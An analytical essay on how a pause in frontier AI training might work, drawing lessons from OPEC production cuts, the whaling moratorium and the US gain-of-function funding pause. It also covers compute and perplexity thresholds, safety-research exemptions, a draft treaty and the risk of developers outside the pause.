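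According to Sweetcrude Reports, talks in late October reached an impasse over Iran and Iraq, and Oman, which is not an OPEC member, couldn't commit to a specific cut until OPEC had settled its own. Meanwhile, OPEC's output rose for a fifth month in a row to a record 33.54 million barrels a day, at least half a million above the limit its members were negotiating (S&P Global Platts, *OPEC October Output Surged to New Record of 33.54 Mil Barrels*, 2016). Some of the growth came from countries whose fields were recovering anyway, but a producer that expects a limit has a reason to pump more beforehand. An AI company that expected a pause would have a similar reason to start its largest training run sooner.

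Toh (2016) reported in *Iran and Iraq Push Back on Saudi Oil Production Pressure* that the two countries were still resisting Saudi pressure the day before the deadline. On 30 November OPEC agreed to cut 1.2 million barrels a day from January. Libya and Nigeria kept their exemptions. Iraq didn't get one and accepted its first quota since the 1990s, according to Wabara (2016) in *How OPEC Agreed A 1.2Mbpd Production Cut*.

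The OPEC deal gave Iran a ceiling of about 3.8 million barrels a day. Wabara describes this as permission to raise output, while Majidyar (2016), in *Iran Welcomes OPEC Deal as Major Victory*, describes it as holding output steady near its pre-sanctions level. On either account, Iran did not have to cut output.

Iraq's hardship was real, so hardship alone doesn't explain who got an exemption. The most likely explanation is that Libya and Nigeria had lost so much production that the other members could tolerate some recovery, whereas exempting Iraq, the second-largest producer, would have put a much heavier burden on Saudi Arabia. If the members of an AI pause reasoned the same way, they would exempt a struggling laboratory more readily than a leader, however good the leader's argument was. Iran's ceiling was a useful compromise between exempting a country and making it cut production. A pause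 could similarly let a company that was behind train up to a fixed level of capability.

The exemptions didn't stop the other members from cutting production. Majidyar reports that the oil price rose by 8% to above $50 a barrel on news of the deal. According to the Maghreb Times, members together delivered more than 90% of their promised cuts in the first month. That figure covers only one month, and a total can hide large differences between countries.

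Compliance with OPEC's cuts varied widely between members in November 2019. By then Nigeria had lost its exemption, and Iran, Libya and Venezuela were exempt. Argus Media's *Opec production dipped in November* reports that the 11 members with targets together achieved 138% compliance. But Nigeria had raised its output instead of cutting it, producing 1.89 million barrels a day against a target of 1.77 million. Angola delivered almost five times its promised cut, largely because its ageing fields were running down. An AI company with no large run planned, like Elm in the earlier example, would also improve a pause's compliance figures without holding anything back.

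Temporary exemptions also lasted longer than planned. An OPEC official told The Maghreb Times in early 2017 that the exemptions would run for six months and that members would then review the numbers. S&P Global reports that Libya was still exempt from OPEC's cuts almost four years later, when its output had recovered to nearly 1.2 million barrels a day. By then Iraq had exceeded its quota for several months and owed the group extra cuts to compensate.

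OPEC and its partners extended the cuts several times, until the arrangement broke down in March 2020. Russia, one of the partners, refused deeper cuts, and Saudi Arabia responded by raising its output. The following month, the producers agreed on much larger cuts. An exemption did not cause the breakdown, and the producers could repair it quickly because each could reduce its output again.

Oil is a poor guide to AI, partly because a country that pumps too much one month can pump less the next, as Iraq had to, while an AI company can't undo what it learned from a forbidden training run. Oil production is also much easier to measure than AI training, since analysts can follow tankers and compare exports with what each government reports. And OPEC's members got a higher price for every barrel they still sold. A company that stopped training would get a safer world but no comparable rise in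 income, so an exempt rival might cause more resentment than Libya did.

### Whaling

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which governments created in 1946 to regulate the industry, agreed in 1982 to halt commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. The moratorium is still in force, but IWC members have used several legal routes to continue whaling.

Under the whaling treaty, a government that formally objects to a decision in time does not have to follow it. Norway objected and still hunts commercially. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to shut Japanese boats out of valuable fishing grounds. Japan then used another clause, which lets any government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. It whaled under such permits from 1987 to 2019, according to the Animal Welfare Institute, a group that campaigns against whaling.

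Iceland never objected, so it also used research permits at first. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) reports that it killed about 90 whales a year from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan. The IWC passed resolutions asking Iceland to reconsider, but these had no force. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and later rejoined with a reservation to the moratorium. Several members dispute the reservation, but Iceland has used it to justify commercial catches since 2006. By leaving and rejoining, Iceland gained much the same freedom as Norway.

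Indigenous communities in places like Alaska and Greenland can hunt whales for subsistence under their own catch limits. This exemption is also unearned in the sense used here, since it rests on need and custom. It has caused much less conflict than the research permits, probably because the hunts are small and the communities don't compete with a whaling industry.

The moratorium greatly reduced whaling despite its exemptions. The commercial catch of IWC members fell from 6,727 whales to 669 in two years, according to Hakai Magazine. Part of that drop was only a change of category, because Japan began catching whales under research permits. But the Animal Welfare Institute (2018) counts 38,539 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland under all exemptions between 1986 and 2018, or about 1,200 a year. That is less than a fifth of the earlier commercial catch.

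Japan's use of research permits rose abruptly once it could no longer hunt commercially. It had killed 840 whales for research in the 31 years before the moratorium, or about 27 a year. In roughly the next two decades it killed 8,715 minke whales for research in the Antarctic alone, or around 400 a year, according to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*. Scientific need alone probably doesn't explain a fifteenfold increase that began with the ban, though researchers may have had new questions. The treaty also allowed Japan to sell the meat, so the research supplied the same product as commercial whaling.

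The Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran the programmes, said it wanted data to assess and manage whale populations in preparation for sustainable commercial whaling under IWC rules. The research question was legitimate, and the commission needed such data. But Japan was using the exemption to prepare for the end of a moratorium that most other members wanted to keep.

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over its second Antarctic whaling programme. In March 2014 the court ruled, by 12 votes to 4, that Japan had not issued the whaling permits for purposes of scientific research. The judges accepted that the programme could broadly count as science, but found that its design was not reasonable for achieving its stated aims. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under it since 2005, and the scientific output was limited. The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits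 and issue no more for that programme.

Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic for one season, then issued itself permits for a new, smaller programme. It announced in December 2018 that it would leave the IWC, left in June 2019, and resumed commercial whaling the next day, but only in its own waters. Closing the loophole therefore led one of the moratorium's most important members to leave, though it also ended Japan's Antarctic hunting, and Japan's commercial quotas have been smaller than those of its last research programmes.

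The main weakness of the research clause was that each government judged its own applications, as Anthropic does under its 14-day wait. The whaling court's test could be useful for an AI pause. The judges asked whether the number of whales killed made sense for the stated purpose, which didn't require them to determine anyone's motives. An independent reviewer could likewise ask whether a safety experiment needed as much computing power as a company had requested.

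Such a reviewer would have to work much faster in AI, because Japan had been issuing permits for 27 years when the court ruled, while an AI company can finish a training run in months. The incentives to defect are also far stronger in AI. Demand for whale meat had been falling for decades, so Japan gave up little by leaving the Antarctic. Inspectors can count dead whales and identify the species, but they would find it harder to tell whether an experiment had made a model safer, more capable or both.

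### Virus research

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread through the air among mammals. It followed accidents with other dangerous agents at federal laboratories. The policy also encouraged scientists to pause similar work already under way, including work the government did not fund (U.S. Government, 2014).

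The policy had one exemption. The head of the agency that funded a project could let it continue by determining in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The test was public need, so, as with the exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that governments have phased out, an applicant couldn't qualify just by showing that stopping would be expensive. Scientists first took their case to the official who managed their grant, and staff decided whether to refer it upwards, according to the U.S. Government's (2014) answers to common questions.

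The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, initially identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. Scientists immediately complained that it was too broad. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, told a government advisory board that the stop order she received included surveillance of circulating viruses, which the policy was not meant to affect. WFDD reports that Matthew Frieman, who studied MERS, thought the timing was terrible because cases were rising.

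Frieman and others were altering the MERS virus so it would make mice sick, which would let them test vaccines and drugs. They argued at a public meeting in December that these changes were unlikely to make the virus more dangerous to people. The argument persuaded Thomas Inglesby, a leading critic of earlier bird flu experiments, according to KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). Frieman got his exemption the next day.

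CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014) reports that within about two months of the start of the pause, the NIH had exempted five MERS projects and two flu projects and had refused no requests. Inglesby was persuaded by the argument that the risk was low, although the official test was urgent need. The NIH seems to have used the exemption partly to correct a definition that had covered work nobody was very worried about. That was sensible, but a narrower definition would have excluded this work without making the pause look easy to escape.

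Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu experiments had helped start the controversy, asked the government to define the experiments of concern more precisely instead of applying for an exemption. He wanted to be able to continue his other experiments.

The government planned to finish its review within a year, but the pause lasted more than three. Advisers commissioned a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages and made their final recommendations in 2016. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a new procedure for reviewing such research. NIH director Francis Collins said 10 of the 21 paused projects had by then received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. He described the new policy, which in effect made the exemption procedure permanent, as "just a way of regularizing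 the process".

Critics thought the new rule still allowed too much. One of its criteria was that no safer method could answer the same question. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, objected that a scientist could always meet this by asking a question that only a dangerous experiment could answer. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that Inglesby would have liked to see the review working before the pause ended. AI companies could exploit a criterion like the one Lipsitch criticized. A company could truthfully claim that it had to train a more capable model to study the dangers of such models.

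However, the reviewers were not always lenient. The health department's panel considered only four projects under the new procedure. It approved two that the pause had stopped, after requiring changes to reduce their risks, and found the high-risk parts of two later proposals unacceptable, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. When the government again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in 2025, the NIH announced that it would not accept requests for exceptions.

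The virus pause is the best of the four cases for studying how officials might judge individual applications, but it offers little evidence about rivalry. A laboratory that resumed work on MERS took no customers from one still waiting to resume work on flu, and scientists whose projects had stopped could often use the money for other research. Enforcement was also simple because the government was paying for the work. AI companies pay for their own training runs, and the virus pause did not bind privately funded research, a gap Lipsitch wanted the government to close. Reviewers could also judge from a proposal which changes to a virus were likely to be dangerous, whereas a company applying to train a frontier model may not know what the model will be able to do until the run is well under way.

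## Can permitted research make up for paused training?

Permitted research can make up for part of the paused training. A company that has stopped its largest training run still has its researchers, computers and existing models, and most proposed pauses let it keep using all three. Some permitted research gives the company a stronger model during the pause, which shortens the delay the pause was meant to cause. Other research produces no stronger model until the pause ends, but lets the company restart faster.

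### Small experiments

Researchers usually test a new training method on small models before using it on large ones. When a method reaches the same capability with less computation, they call the gain algorithmic progress. Some of this work is dull, such as working out how much code to put in the training data (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. A ban on large training runs would still allow these experiments and would free more computers for them.

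If the pause forbids all frontier pretraining, small experiments mostly prepare a faster restart. A company that finds a better pretraining method during the pause can't use it on a frontier model until the ban ends. It will then have the better method and probably more chips, so it could soon be close to where it would have been without the pause. An unusually large jump in capabilities would follow the months of delay. Zach Stein-Perlman raised a version of this problem in a comment on David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026). He argued that companies under a capability limit would keep accumulating algorithmic progress, and that the pacing would probably end suddenly if China stole that progress.

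How much researchers could learn without large runs is disputed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research staff can substitute for computing power. They can in the first of the paper's two models. The second accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed to study frontier AI, and in it staff and computing power are complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra computation. If the second model is right, a pause on large runs would also slow the research it permits.

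### What a compute threshold is worth after six months

Under a compute threshold, companies can apply each new method immediately in a run just below the limit, without waiting for the restart. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is nearly a threefold improvement a year, though the paper's range of five to 14 months means it could be anywhere from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate, which used benchmark results, was higher and also had a wide range. The table therefore shows annual rates of threefold and sixfold, and how far a regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep the strongest permitted model from improving.

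| Time since the threshold was set | Extra value of the same computation, at threefold a year | Threshold needed, as a share of the original | Extra value, at sixfold a year | Threshold needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 14% | 88% | 23% | 81% |
| Six months | 73% | 58% | 145% | 41% |
| One year | 200% | 33% | 500% | 17% |

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a company cancels a run ten times that size. A permitted run would match the cancelled one after about 25 months at the threefold rate, or about 15 months at the sixfold rate.

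A fixed threshold still slows companies down, because it stops them from adding computation. If a company would otherwise increase its training computation fivefold a year, threefold algorithmic progress would make its runs 15 times more effective after a year without a limit, but only three times more effective under the threshold. Without a limit, the company would make that threefold gain in about five months, so a one-year threshold sets the company back about seven months. With sixfold algorithmic progress, the delay is a little under six months.

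These figures may overstate how fast a threshold erodes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They tested some improvements on small models and surveyed the literature on others, but could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold would lose 19% of its force in six months, rather than the 42% in the table. A threshold that kept runs from growing would presumably limit the gains that depend on scale, leaving companies to rely more on the slower kind of progress.

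Automation, by contrast, tends to speed up research. The Free Press Journal reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models, although the company credits the steep improvement in its 2026 pretraining mainly to long-term research and investment in computing. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a rapid series of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. The historical rates all come from years when people did nearly all the research, so a regulator who used them to schedule reductions in the threshold could fall behind within months.

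### Getting more out of existing models

Training an existing model further shortens the delay directly, because the company has a better model as soon as the training finishes. The company can also improve the software around the model. Raschka explains that this software lets the model apply its knowledge to a task.

A pause on pretraining would not have prevented the gains that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and raised its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The score rose to 86.7% when DeepSeek had the trained model attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer.

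The second gain came from using more computation on each answer, which also shortens the delay immediately. Serving millions of customers this way is expensive because the company pays for the extra computation every time. A company that used it only for its own research could afford far more per question, and many supporters of a pause see the greatest danger in such research.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress of this kind would continue under a pretraining limit. He compared open-weight reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Among models built on pretrained models that predicted text equally well, scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured prediction on code, web text or other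 data.

If the same held for the leading companies, a six-month halt to pretraining improvements would delay progress by about three months, with an interval of one and a half to four months. Ivanov treats this as the most a limit could achieve and warns that the result may not apply to closed models. Companies under a limit would probably move staff and computers from pretraining to the work still allowed, speeding that work up. But post-training may also run short of easy gains if the underlying model never improves.

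In the five-company model, if permitted work halves the lost progress, the lost ground and the added safety, every payoff also halves and the critical discount factor for a universal pause stays at 0.375. The pause achieves less but is no harder to sustain. If permitted work instead halves only the progress and sales that each company gives up, from 5 to 2.5, a company receives 7.5 by complying and 8 by breaching, and the critical discount factor falls to 0.063. If it halves only the added safety, each company receives 0 from a universal pause, the same as it would without one.

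A pause that covers only training still lets companies sell existing models and adapt them for customers, which is mostly helpful because it brings in money and adds little danger. It also lets them use those models intensively inside the company to find better training methods, which is closer to harmful.

### Would a limit on perplexity work better?

Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity would account for improvements in pretraining methods, which a compute threshold misses. Perplexity is simple to calculate. In Raschka's example, the developer gives the model the first three words of "I really like chocolate" and looks up the probability it assigned to the fourth. The developer does this for every token, or fragment of text, in a test set, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities.

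In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI models' scores on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. The scores have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. Microsoft has since tested its own MAI-2 Base model on the same sample with OpenAI's permission. It scored 0.819, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the statement that thezvi reproduces.

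OpenAI's models have gained new abilities as their scores fell, but nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time, as thezvi points out, so this doesn't show that a particular score produces a particular ability. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

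Mint's *Explained* reproduces Pachocki's list of four weaknesses in his own measure. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also misses advances outside pretraining, above all chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes a model drastically more capable without reducing its perplexity. Finally, nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. Near that minimum, a small improvement in the score would correspond to a large gain in ability.

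The third weakness is the most serious for a pause, since DeepSeek's gains would not have counted. The fourth makes it hard to choose a limit, because negotiators would not know how much of the remaining gap they were allowing a model to close. A model that went from 0.76 to 0.70 would have closed 13% of that gap if the floor were 0.3, but 38% if it were 0.6.

Google DeepMind researchers add that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 45% and one wrong token 46% would have a fairly low score of 0.80, but its first choice would be wrong every time.

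Manheim objects that a score limit could treat companies unfairly. Before a model reads text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Anthropic's tokenizer makes more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict and Anthropic's models get lower scores. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well overall, but one company splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200. If the first model scores 0.84, the second scores 0.70. Under a limit of 0.70, the second company would have to stop while the first could continue, even though neither model is better. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrected the scores of a range of models for this effect and found that the changes ranged from zero to more than 20%.

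Several OpenAI employees replied to Manheim that they had made no specific proposal and that the scores were easy to adjust. The adjustment does seem easy. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing a model's total error by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on how anyone splits the text. Manheim was more concerned about trust. He thought a company acting in good faith wouldn't leave its rivals to explain why a rule needed adjusting to be fair. The adjustment also doesn't fix Pachocki's first weakness, because a company that had trained on more code like the test sample would still look more advanced than it was.

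Companies could also manipulate the score. Stein-Perlman thinks it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities its developer cares about. Manheim replied that pretraining perplexity is harder to game than most measures, though he agreed that a company could easily sabotage its score on a known test set. A secret test set would help, but OpenAI's own code could hardly serve as one because OpenAI already has it.

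Perplexity looks more useful as an early warning than as the only limit in a pause. Negotiators would be able to use it to see that pretraining had advanced before anyone knew what the new model could do. To slow overall progress, they would also have to restrict post-training or test the finished models.

### Should a pause exempt safety research?

A pause that stopped safety research would defeat its purpose. Supporters want time to learn how to monitor and control AI systems, and Pachocki's limit would stay in place until researchers build better monitors. Researchers also need strong models to study. Anthropic's 14-day wait already exempts safety research.

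But some of the best-known safety methods are now used to build products. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better clip in each pair. A second network learned to predict those choices, and its predictions became the robot's reward. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

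OpenAI later applied the method to language models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released the same year. A regulator in 2017 would have had every reason to classify the backflip experiment as safety research, and so would have exempted a technique that later did more for AI products than most openly commercial research.

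A second case comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained one model to check each step of another model's reasoning, instead of only the final answer as usual. The safety argument was that a model should learn reasoning people approve of, not just any reasoning that reaches the right result. The safer method was also more capable. When choosing among many attempted solutions to a set of hard problems, the step-by-step checker picked a correct one 78% of the time, against 72% for the usual kind.

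Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, defended the work on human feedback in 2023, arguing that it was a necessary step towards studying harder alignment problems and that companies would have found something similar before long. In his view, holding it back would mainly have led people to underestimate their models until someone released the hidden ability all at once. This is a fair defence of doing the research in an ordinary year, but a weaker argument for an exemption. A pause would close the other routes to the same product, so a company that could call its work safety research would have the only one left.

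Safety progress is also hard to measure separately from capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability across many models and found that scores on many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability and training compute. A company could therefore make its model more capable and truthfully report progress on safety.

Some kinds of safety research are much less likely to make up for paused training. Testing an existing model for dangerous abilities, examining its internal workings, or building a monitor for it doesn't usually produce a stronger model, although the findings may suggest how to build one. Safety and capability research overlap most in work on training methods. Drafters could exempt testing, examination and monitoring outright but attach conditions to research on training methods, such as barring the company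 from selling the resulting model or using it for other research until the pause ends. The company would still learn from the experiment, so it could still progress faster once the pause ended.

A pause could require companies to publish what they find in permitted research. That would stop an exempt company from keeping an advantage over the others in the pause, and would spread useful safety methods. It would also share any capability gains with developers outside the pause, so the requirement suits monitoring tools much better than training methods.

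### A treaty that restricts research as well

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if built with present methods, has drafted a treaty that would close most of these routes. Its Technical Governance Team published the draft in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need monitoring. Post-training would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, which would stop companies from moving their effort to that stage.

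The draft also forbids research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban covers work on better training methods and designs, including the small experiments that would otherwise make the threshold less effective, and on ways to spread a training run across many scattered computers. People could keep using existing AI systems, and the draft allows exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

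If a company can use research to get 73% more out of the same computation in six months, a treaty meant to limit training for decades has to slow that research or keep lowering the limit. If efficiency triples every year, in less than three years a run at the treaty's limit would achieve as much as a run 20 times larger would have at the start.

Most of the objections concern useful research that the ban would also block. A method that makes training cheaper also lets a hospital or a university build a useful small model at lower cost, and the treaty would forbid finding it. Read strictly, the treaty could have forbidden the 2017 experiment on human feedback, and with it much of later alignment research. An official would have to decide which ideas count as dangerous, so companies would have the same reasons to lobby over definitions as in any other pause, and the definitions would be vaguer.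 In the United States, a ban on publishing research would probably face a constitutional challenge over free speech. Researchers can also do much of the forbidden work on a small number of chips, or on paper. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for such an agreement and that new development methods could weaken it.

Stein-Perlman shares MIRI's view that a limit has to slow AI research and not only training runs, but he would rather cap computing power than forbid research topics. His second choice is a required delay before companies deploy new models. If a cap covered experiments as well as large training runs, nobody would have to judge what an experiment was for, and a company's capabilities research and safety research would draw on the same allowance. The cap would also limit AI systems that do research, because they need computing power to run. How much it would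 slow human researchers depends on whether staff can substitute for computing power, which Whitfill and Wu left open. If they can, a company could partly offset the cap by hiring more researchers.

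## What happens when some developers are outside the pause?

Training that a pause stops in one place may start somewhere else. Economists call this leakage and mostly study it in climate policy. If one country taxes carbon emissions, for example, some of its steelmaking may move to a country that doesn't. A small leak of emissions does little damage because the harm depends on the world's total. The danger from AI depends more on the most capable model anyone has, so one well-equipped developer outside the pause could undo much of what it achieves.

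### How a pause leaks

Customers have little reason to leave the paused companies when a pause begins, because those companies still sell their existing models. They leave when an outsider offers a better model, or one nearly as good for less money. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Customers who switch also help pay for the outsider's next training run.

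Researchers can leave sooner and take their knowledge with them. But Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates told them this. This is his own account, and the company was growing and still training models at the time. Researchers who value responsible practices might tolerate a six-week delay, but they would find a year without large runs much harder to accept.

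Investors have so far tolerated a short delay. Anthropic disclosed its delay in its prospectus, which also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Tech Trenches notes. The company still raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market listing on record.

Computing power moves to developers outside the pause more slowly, because a paused company can still use the chips it owns for experiments and for serving customers. But if it cancels a chip order or gives up a data-centre lease, an outsider can take over the chips or the lease, perhaps at a lower price.

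| Who keeps training | What it would probably gain first | How soon it could reach the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company that declines to join | Customers and senior researchers | Within a few months, if it isn't there already |
| A small developer below a size threshold | Researchers and investment | A year or two from scratch, or sooner from an open-weight model |
| A government or military programme | Contractors' staff and computers | At once, if a leading company does the training |
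| A foreign developer | Customers, then investment | Six to 12 months for the best Chinese developers, by Amodei's estimate |

### How long are the leads?

Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He had a reason to describe the leads as short, because he was defending Anthropic's six-week delay as a real sacrifice.

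Epoch AI's measurements are close to his. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its capabilities index. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks alone.

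These figures compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, though several of the strongest open models are Chinese. They may also be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't easily tune their models to, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch AI's average, the gap would grow from four months to nearly eight, which is within Amodei's range for China. The post also notes that some outside providers run open models badly, which makes the models look weaker than they are and the gap look larger.

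Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days can be compared with these leads. The simplest assumption is that the wait delays a company by its full length, two to three months, and doesn't delay outsiders. The effect could be larger, because the wait would apply to one model after another. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate the total delay if the wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. In that forecast, the full automation of AI research came about two months later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work came about 3.5 to 5 months later. Lifland stresses that both estimates are highly uncertain.

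The table shows each lead minus each delay, with "a few months" counted as three. A negative number means the outsider has moved ahead.

| Outsider | Lead over it now | Lead left after losing 2–3 months | Lead left after losing 3.5–5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading American company | 3 months | 0 to 1 | −2 to −0.5 |
| Best open-weight models, overall | 4 months | 1 to 2 | −1 to 0.5 |
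| Best open-weight models, cyber tasks | 6–7 months | 3 to 5 | 1 to 3.5 |
| Best Chinese models, by Amodei's estimate | 6–12 months | 3 to 10 | 1 to 8.5 |

An American company that waited alone could lose its whole lead to a domestic rival, so a wait of this length makes commercial sense only if it binds every American company. If it bound no Chinese companies, the Americans would probably still be ahead afterward, though perhaps not by much.

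Lifland estimates much smaller effects for Anthropic's voluntary measures. In the model, the six-week pretraining delay has an effect of only two to three days because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait kept up for years would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. If these estimates are roughly right, Anthropic has so far given up much less than six weeks of its lead.

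A month's lead also represents more progress than it did a year ago. According to WPXI, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that waits 60 days gives up about as much improvement as it would have by waiting 120 days the year before.

### Leading companies that decline to join

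The most worrying outsider is a leading company, because it already has the staff, chips and customers. If it is three months behind when its rivals begin a one-year pause, and it keeps up its pace, it catches up after three months and ends the year nine months ahead. It may slow down once it has no leader to imitate, but each company in the pause would still have the same reason to leave as if the outsider had been exempted.

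Meta came closest to this position in the autumn of 2026, although there was no pause to refuse. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded to Amodei's September essay by writing that each laboratory has a duty and good reason to go only as fast as safety allows. According to Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would".

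Zuckerberg argued that customers won't use agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for the harm they cause. Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* reports that he also committed Meta to spending most of its computing power on products instead of on AI that improves itself, and that he supported independent evaluators. Customer demand and liability do give companies a reason to prevent harms that a customer would notice, but they are weaker incentives to prevent a disaster that falls mostly on people who never bought the product, or one so large that the company couldn't pay for it.

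Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward", as quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Google then released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. They included Argon at the start of October, the flagship Carbon later that month, and Neon, the fourth, on 18 November. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) reports that Neon ranked first on an independent index of coding agents and third on the same firm's general index. On 29 November, a day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in his second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's leap, according to Constantin.

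In *AI #196*, thezvi mentions that OpenAI, which had paused some of its own training in September, released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November. Anthropic released three models between its first and second pacing essays, though it also held back some launches while it improved its misuse detection.

None of this shows that rivals took advantage of Anthropic's restraint. Companies plan releases months ahead, and Google had introduced its first Gemini 4 model before Anthropic disclosed the delay in late October. Anthropic would not have finished the delayed model for some time anyway, so any competitive disadvantage would probably not appear until 2027.

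An earlier case gives a better idea of what a developer loses by pausing, though the evidence again comes from Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that the company held back its Mythos model for about four months, from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic still had the model during that time and could use what it learned from it, whereas under a training pause it would have had no new model.

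### Small developers and size thresholds

Lawmakers often exempt small companies from AI rules. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Illinois's SB 315, a bill on frontier AI safety, uses the same revenue threshold, and the federal FRONTIER Act would set one ten times higher. These measures deal with safety practices and don't stop anyone from training, but the drafters of a pause could borrow their thresholds.

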